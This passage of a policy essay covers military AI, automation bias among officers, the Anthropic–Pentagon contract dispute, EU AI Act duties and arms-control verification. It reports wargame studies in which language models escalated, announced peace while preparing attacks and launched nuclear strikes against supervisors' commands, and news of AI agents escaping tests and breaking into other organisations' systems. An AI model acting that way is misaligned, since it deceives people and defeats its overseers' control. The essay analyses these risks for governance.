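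A language model then combines the label with other intelligence and writes a paragraph for the duty officer, reporting that two sources have seen a launcher. One is the drone. The other is a message from a neighbouring unit, whose soldiers were watching the same drone's video. A careful analyst would notice that both reports come from the same drone, but the model might not. It might also leave out the doubt because its training rewarded confident summaries, which would be a failure of alignment.

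Suppose one in ten such lorries is a launcher, and the classifier is nine times as likely to apply the label to a launcher as to another lorry. After the drone's report, there is a 50 per cent chance that this lorry is a launcher. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the chance to 90 per cent. An officer who wrongly believes there are two independent sources is therefore 90 per cent sure when the evidence justifies only 50 per cent.

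An officer fourteen hours into a shift receives forty AI recommendations an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. Finding the original video and the neighbouring unit's message would take ten minutes. The last thirty recommendations looked fine, so the officer approves the strike without checking either source, and the army can still truthfully say that a human made the decision.

### Do officers trust machines too much?

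Psychologists call the officer's mistake automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds per picture to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people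 aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who did the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. These shares are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2 per cent chance.

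The researchers also measured algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and found it in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts people who kept their first answer after correct advice, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The gap remained after they allowed for how well people did in practice rounds, so skill at recognising aircraft does not explain it. But the cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians and took the survey three years later.

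Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they said it was still being tested. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct in this experiment, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-judged trust. If real officers behave the same way, a manufacturer's claim about testing will affect which strikes they approve, whether or not the claim is true.

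The cadets risked nothing and finished in about 12 minutes, so the experiment cannot show how exhaustion or fear would affect decisions. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas our duty officer saw the machine's answer first, which makes independent judgement harder. The experiment also could not test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm and nobody looks.

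More accurate software does not necessarily make human checks more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and wary officers catch half of them, so five get through. Its replacement makes only one mistake in 100, but the officers relax and catch one mistake in ten, so on average 0.9 get through. The new system is much safer, although its officers contribute almost nothing. If the enemy then builds better decoys and the system again makes 10 mistakes in 100, the relaxed officers let nine through, almost twice as many as with the old system.

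### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders could also ask a language model whether and how to respond to an attack. The first tests of this used models that are now old. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries that could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Every model tended to escalate early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

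Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models over longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

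No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing. At most, they reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, though they had not been instructed to deceive. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other two models but only 33 per cent of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a time limit. One model that seemed passive when time was unlimited became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. An army that tested a model only in exercises without time pressure could therefore badly misjudge the advice the model would give in an emergency.

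*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. It concludes that nobody has a way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

These games are weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is. Payne's models were playing to win and had no generals, allies or voters to restrain them, whereas a person could ignore the recommendations of a real AI adviser. A model may also act differently in an obvious game than in a real crisis. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate the frequency of rare events, and the developers have since released stronger models that may behave differently. There have been too few real nuclear crises to check the results against. The simulations are more useful for finding faults that an army should look for before it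 relies on a model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about nuclear proliferation and arms control.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic argued that its model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its biggest government customer, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), wanted to keep that use open. The contract terms had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

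At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days. If it refused, the department would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for essential industries. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

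Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called him "a liar" with a "God complex".

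The department also had stronger arguments. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work when it matters, and Claude had once refused requests from researchers at a federal health agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders, unlike the head of a company, also answer to voters for how the country fights.

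Anthropic accepted that military decisions belonged to the department. It had also fixed the health agency's problem, which arose because the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic's technical point was that language models can diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision. Neither side disputed this in court.

Anthropic worried that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the department worried that it would refuse to attack legitimate targets. Nobody could rule out either failure. At a hearing in May, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and another judge, Gregory Katsas, called it unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges saw this as a reason to let the department exclude Anthropic,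 but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model fire weapons.

An "all lawful uses" term would have restrained the department very little, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than the rules governments had agreed on in Geneva. It was also fragile, because the company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

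On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August the federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case depended on a law about risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", so the department did not have to show hostile intent.

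The second designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

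Neither ruling settles whether a language model is fit to control a weapon. Replacing Claude with a model from a company that raises no objection would solve the department's contract problem, but the new model may also be too unreliable for that use.

### Does AI advice add errors or prevent them?

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. He warns that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations without ever choosing to hand over decisions. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. He also concedes that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants them to develop these now.

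American experience shows how strong the pressure for speed is. Kahn and colleagues report that an army corps using the Maven Smart System, which finds and organises possible targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the US military says that people make the final decisions, but this does not show how long they spend on each one.

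The case for AI advice is that people under pressure make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Had they trusted the system more, the passengers would have lived. Software can also store the locations of hospitals, and it does not get tired.

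An army can apply both Liao's warning and the *Vincennes* case to the same software. A system that can only question an attack, for instance by warning that an aircraft may be an airliner, gives the crew a reason to pause. When it is wrong, the army usually loses a target. A system that proposes attacks can cause civilian deaths when it is wrong and the officer is too busy to notice. The difference in risk is smaller in missile defence, where a crew that heeds a mistaken warning not to fire could lose its ship.

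### What a useful rule would specify

Neither the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen nor the Geneva phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" fixes how much control is enough. Kahn and colleagues note that the 2025 Geneva draft also tells governments to take measures against automation bias. None of this would have changed what happened to the lorry by the warehouse. A rule that could have changed it would have to settle four matters:

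- Which decisions people must make. The rule should cover each choice of target, not only the start of an operation, and also the choice of how sure the software must be before it recommends a target.
- How much time they get. If a proper check takes ten minutes and 40 recommendations arrive each hour, the army needs seven officers on duty, or it must cut the flow to six an hour for each officer it has. Missile defence would need an exception, limited to incoming weapons.
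- What information they see. The officer needs the original video, the age of each report, and a warning when two reports come from the same source. The officer should also know how often the software has been wrong in similar conditions, and should record a judgement before seeing the machine's.
- Who answers for the result. A duty officer who had ten minutes and did not look should answer for the strike. If the officer had 90 seconds, the commander who set that pace should. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check the names produced by Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. In that case too, responsibility would rest mainly with senior commanders.

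## What does the European Union bring to these talks?

No European Union (EU) official could sign a rule of that kind for any army. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and its AI Act of 2024 does not cover AI that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software used only to find vehicles for French artillery falls outside the Act, but its maker has to follow the Act if a police force buys the same software to look for stolen cars.

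The EU can attach conditions to its own money. Its defence fund has nearly 8 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, and none of it may pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no possibility of "meaningful human control" over strikes on humans. Member states can still pay for such weapons themselves.

The EU has more authority over civilian AI than over weapons. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed a convention on AI, human rights and democracy negotiated by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries. The United States and Britain signed it the same day. The convention does not cover national defence. The EU can therefore make binding promises on biological misuse and loss of control, but only where the danger comes from companies that sell AI models in Europe. Promises on weapons have to come from the 27 member governments.

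### What a developer has to do

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and the strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

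In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they obey the law, and others must show this some other way. Signatories have to examine four systemic risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code covers models that resist shutdown, copy themselves or evade oversight. Chinese and Western scientists listed much the same dangers in Beijing in 2024.

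Before releasing a model, a signatory decides how much risk it would accept and compares its test results with that limit, allowing a margin for error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will not release a model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points or more. Its tests show an uplift of 12 points, and it adds 5 in case they missed something. The total of 17 is under the limit, so the company can release the model. If the next model's uplift is 16 points, the total is 21, and the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. A signatory must also send the Commission a report on the model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

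Each company sets its own limit, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions. The Commission can challenge a limit that looks too generous, but the code sets no common figure. Washington and Beijing would also lack a common figure if they tried to agree on an absolute standard for downloadable models.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise than anything the United States and China have published for their incident channel:

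- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

European officials could therefore receive a report on an American model that no federal law requires the company to give Washington.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published in August 2025. The Act still binds Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. The Commission could order such a company to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model, but this would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

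### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million.

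Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face a formal investigation. In October the Commission asked both about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

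Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, because both companies were testing their models at the time and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that arise from development. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thinks happened with Hugging Face.

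On that reading, the Commission can act only after a model has escaped. The EU could promise Washington and Beijing that it would investigate an escape, but not that it would prevent one by supervising a company's internal tests. The Anthropic cases are less clear than OpenAI's because a testing partner had misconfigured the exercise and given Claude real internet access. A judge would have to decide whose risk assessment had failed.

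An investigation could give European officials facts to use in talks. It could also make Washington less willing to include them, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission's reputation for firmness has also suffered. It faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). The delay does not change the duties of companies that develop frontier models.

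### Twenty-seven governments on weapons

EU members vote separately at the UN and do not always agree on military AI. Austria, which leads the General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), argues that the laws of war already require human control and judgment. In August 2025, France and Germany joined eight other EU members and Norway in a working paper on the "human element". Bruun and colleagues cite it for the view that the kind of human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The two positions are compatible, but a government that starts from the second has more room to approve a weapon that operates with little supervision.

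Fifteen of the 27 EU members, including Austria, France and Germany, were among the 42 governments that signed a statement in September 2025 saying they were ready to negotiate in Geneva. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states did not sign. All five have reason to fear Russia and may not want to rule out weapons that could help them against a larger army, though Finland, which also borders Russia, did sign. The Netherlands did not sign either, perhaps because a Dutch diplomat was chairing the talks.

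When the General Assembly voted on LAWS that December, Poland was the only EU member to abstain, and none voted no. France was the only EU member to vote against a different resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In that resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel, North Korea and three other countries also voted no, but China did not.

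France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and it had already promised to keep people in control of the decision to use them. The UN text also covers the networks that carry warnings and orders. A government could sincerely promise that only its president will order a launch and still refuse UN rules on its radar software.

No EU member voted against or abstained on a third resolution that day, which called for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. EU governments seem to agree most easily on resolutions that call only for talks.

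The European Parliament has gone further than most national governments in opposing lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2018 it voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to call for negotiations on a ban, and in January 2021 it repeated its call for an EU strategy to prohibit them. The resolutions are not binding, because the Parliament has no power over national armies.

France chose milder wording for the declaration on human control that it presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The governments that endorsed it promised not to leave life-and-death decisions to a weapon operating "completely outside human control". French policy likewise rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but leaves room for partly autonomous ones. The Paris text would probably allow a drone that loses its radio link to hunt tanks for ten minutes inside an area its commander has chosen, because the drone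 would not be "completely" outside human control.

### What Europeans are asking for

European politicians began complaining about Europe's absence as soon as Trump and Xi revived the AI talks. During the Beijing summit in May, Michael Bloss, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that Europe had to realise it was not at the table and needed to speak with one strong voice. After the Washington summit, the economist Alicia García Herrero wrote in The Brussels Times that neither power intended to slow down and that Europe was not part of the conversation (*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*).

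By the autumn, however, European governments were mostly asking for more than a place in the US–China dialogue. Finland and Norway, which is not an EU member, launched a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it and the EU backed it, according to Uuk. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the initiative on 28 October, Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The most ambitious demand so far is from Zoltán Tanács, a Hungarian minister. He wants the EU to start negotiations on an international agreement under which EU experts could slow or stop the development of risky models, Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* on 1 December.

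Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to give European experts that power over American and Chinese companies. The EU could adopt some of the smaller proposals without their permission. Before EU leaders met in Dublin in November, Finland and Estonia asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for when a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. If Europe ever received a warning through the US–China channel, these contacts and evaluators would know how to respond. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

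### Choosing a forum

Each existing forum leaves out one of the three powers or much of the subject.

| Forum | United States | China | EU | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits that began at Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attention has drifted away from extreme risks |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes, at working level | Yes | Yes | Leaves out military AI |
| G7 | Yes | No | Yes | China has no say |
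| EU–China digital talks | No | Yes | Yes | No power over American developers |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | Europe learns only what it is told |

The AI summits have become less suitable for technical negotiation between the United States, China and the EU as successive hosts have widened the subject towards investment and development. At the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, all three signed a declaration that named biotechnology and loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China and the EU signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later.

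All 193 UN members met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had ranked help with building AI capacity first in the consultations, while most other participants put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who stressed growth and adoption. The EU's delegate, Roberto Viola, spoke for all 27 members and warned against a race to the bottom. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the resolution that set up the dialogue restricts it to non-military AI. The dialogue can help other countries understand the risks, but it is unlikely to produce rules for American and Chinese developers.

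The EU takes part in the G7, the group of large advanced economies. At their June summit in Évian, where China had no seat, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. President Emmanuel Macron of France telephoned Xi beforehand, a call that Quartz (2026) described as "unprecedented". The call let Xi comment, but a Chinese regulator has no reason to follow incident rules that seven other governments and the EU have written.

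The EU also has its own digital talks with China, and officials discussed AI at a session in Beijing in September 2023. In *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance*, a comment piece in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, 彭 (2026) takes it as given that the two should cooperate and treats where and how as the open questions. The most useful subject would be Chinese open-weight models, which Europeans can download and which the AI Act covers if their developers offer them in Europe. European officials could ask how Chinese companies test these models before release, a question Beijing might find less threatening from Brussels than from Washington.

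Beijing has its own reasons for encouraging Europe, since it is also building a rival institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Meanwhile, the EU has moved closer to Washington. In June it joined Germany and the Netherlands in becoming a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals. European officials who present themselves as neutral would have to explain that membership.

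Washington and Beijing could also keep their talks bilateral and inform the EU of the results. They would not have to change their delegations, and the EU would hear about an incident without bargaining over the rules. But the EU would depend on their goodwill. An American official might hesitate to tell Brussels about an escaped AI agent if the Commission could then fine its developer.

### Would a third power make agreement harder?

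James Lewis, who called an international AI agreement premature in his article for CEPA, thinks every additional participant makes agreement harder. He expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to take part, and he considers the UN too large to start the discussion. He also doesn't want company executives to take part as equals with states, because their presence could turn a negotiation into a seminar.

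Simple arithmetic supports him. To use invented numbers, if each power had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a draft, two powers would both accept it 64 per cent of the time, but three would all accept it only 51 per cent of the time. The EU would be an especially difficult third party if all 27 members had to approve. Even if each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting, all 27 would accept only 76 per cent of the time.

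EU member states can usually approve an agreement about AI models by qualified majority, which means 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Under this rule, a single reluctant government could not block it.

The arithmetic also assumes that a new participant brings nothing the others want. If European participation raised Washington's and Beijing's chances of accepting from 80 to 90 per cent each, all three would accept 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the original two would without Europe. Lewis's objection therefore depends on how much Europe can offer.

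The EU's greatest strength in these talks is access to its market. An American or Chinese developer that wants to sell in Europe must already assess the risks of biological misuse and loss of control. If the three powers accepted one another's tests, a company could test a model once and sell it in all three markets. Companies would gain from that even if their governments remained suspicious of one another. The EU can use this advantage only if developers think its market is worth the burden of its rules, because they can otherwise delay or withhold products there.

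Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage, but it is harder to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. China badly wants these machines, so permission to buy them would be a powerful inducement. But the Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences, and it has kept the most advanced machines out of China with strong American encouragement. Washington would almost certainly oppose trading them for promises about AI safety. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that the American official in charge of Pax Silica acknowledged ASML's importance and said that Washington wants Europe to have "a seat at the AI table". The official was inviting Europe to join an American coalition whose members had to be "fundamentally aligned" with the United States.

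Europe can also make an agreement more acceptable to other countries. Governments in Africa or Latin America might see a deal between Washington and Beijing as the two leading countries protecting their lead. European governments have long worked with these countries on arms treaties, including the landmine ban, and more than 150 governments have voted for each of the General Assembly resolutions on LAWS that Austria has led. Such support matters more for rules on downloadable models than for a telephone line between two capitals, because a developer in a third country could undermine the rules.

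Europe has much less to offer in restraint, because it has few frontier developers, and for now a promise to slow down would change little. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else, according to the UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) concludes that the EU lacks the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete on equal terms. European governments are trying to change that. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that on 3 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced projects by eight large companies, including a plan by Mistral and ASML to build computing capacity in Europe.

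Lewis is right about how to begin. Washington and Beijing could settle the rules of their incident channel between themselves, then open them to others. The Missile Technology Control Regime, his example of technical thresholds, grew in a similar way, from the G7 countries in 1987 to 35 members. The two governments would still benefit from consulting European officials before the text is final, because the Commission already has working definitions and deadlines and may soon have evidence from two investigations. Europe also has a direct interest in the channel's warnings, since Punto Informatico lists European websites among the targets that AI agents attacked in 2026.

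## How could governments check that the others keep their word?

Suppose two rival governments each gain 2 a year while both keep a promise, and either could gain an extra 1 this year by cheating. With probability d the other government finds out, and the cooperation ends for good. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one. Keeping the promise is the better choice when

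d ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ

The government is weighing a certain gain now against a possible loss later. Next year's cooperation is worth 2δ to it today, the following year's is worth 2δ², and all future cooperation is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.8, that total is 8, so cheating carries an expected loss of 8d, where d is the chance of discovery. This loss cancels out the gain of 1 when d reaches 12.5 per cent. A less patient government with a δ of 0.5 values future cooperation at only 2, so d must reach 50 per cent. If δ is below one third, future cooperation is worth less than 1, and even certain discovery would not deter cheating.

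### Why hope of a decisive lead matters

Leaders care less about future cooperation if they expect to lose office or think the agreement will collapse anyway. In a race for powerful AI, a government may also care less because it hopes for a decisive lead and expects that it will soon not need its rival's cooperation. If it sees a 25 per cent chance of this each year, a δ of 0.8 falls to 0.6, and the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 12.5 to 33 per cent. The gain from cheating may also be much larger than 1 in such a race. If the gain is 4 and δ is 0.6, even certain discovery would not deter cheating.

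Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that states usually hold one another to promises through repeated dealings, but a state with an overwhelming lead in AI might stop caring how others treat it. They doubt that any country will get so far ahead, but leaders who merely hope for such a lead will still put less weight on the future.

False alarms weaken agreements too. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of years and each report ends the cooperation, honest governments can expect less from keeping their word. With a δ of 0.8, the required chance of discovery rises from 12.5 to 20 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because real governments would probably argue over an ambiguous report before abandoning an agreement. The figures also assume that discovery has consequences, and inspections would do little to deter a government that expects its rival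 only to complain.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Their count does not show whether governments broke unverified agreements more often.

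### Autonomous weapons and sealed records

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked much the same in its canister, which they did by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses this episode to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides accept.

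Inspectors cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether a person approves its attacks, because a software update can make it autonomous. In *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann explains that inspecting the software would not solve this, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

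Inspectors could count large armed drones, because bomb bays and the attachment points under the wings are visible. A ban on all armed drones would therefore be fairly easy to check, but around 40 countries own them and, in Altmann's view, will not give them up soon. Governments could still limit the number of large ones or exchange photographs and sizes of each type, as European countries have exchanged photographs, gun calibres and weights of their tanks. These measures would do little about small drones, which Russia and Ukraine build by the million in ordinary workshops.

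Test records would show how carefully an army had checked a weapon. But they would also show an enemy when the weapon fails, and they cannot prove that soldiers are using the software the engineers tested.

Altmann's solution is to check human control after each attack. The method, which he and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013, works in steps:

- The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The drone separately records when it fired.
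- Software turns each recording into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from its hash.
- The station sends its code to the drone immediately, which shows that the two were in contact. An international organisation later collects the codes from both.
- Months afterwards, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of the original recordings and checks that they still produce the same codes.

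The organisation would need few recordings. If one attack in 100 had no human control, a random sample of 14 would have a 13 per cent chance of including at least one such attack, enough to deter the patient government in the formula. Deterring the impatient government would take a sample of 69. These figures hold only if the army recorded every attack and inspectors can recognise a violation.

An army could leave the recorders off some drones, and inspectors would notice only if they had their own list of attacks. Soldiers could also stage a video in which an operator approves whatever the software suggests, so the record would prove that an operator was in contact with the weapon but not that they used their own judgement. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record remote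 attacks. The codes reveal nothing useful to an enemy, but the recordings reveal tactics, so the organisation has to wait to see them.

Armies that want drones to keep hunting for targets after losing their radio link would find Altmann's rule too strict. An agreement that allowed such drones could instead require a record of the area, time limit and target types the commander set before launch.

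Observers on the battlefield can look for other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. The damage is much weaker evidence. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that blamed outdated data in Maven, the American targeting system. Observers could not tell from the ruins what an officer had checked.

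The experts in Geneva could include attack records in the instrument they are to develop over the next two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, has urged them to aim for "the strongest possible" text, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Biology and the problem of false alarms

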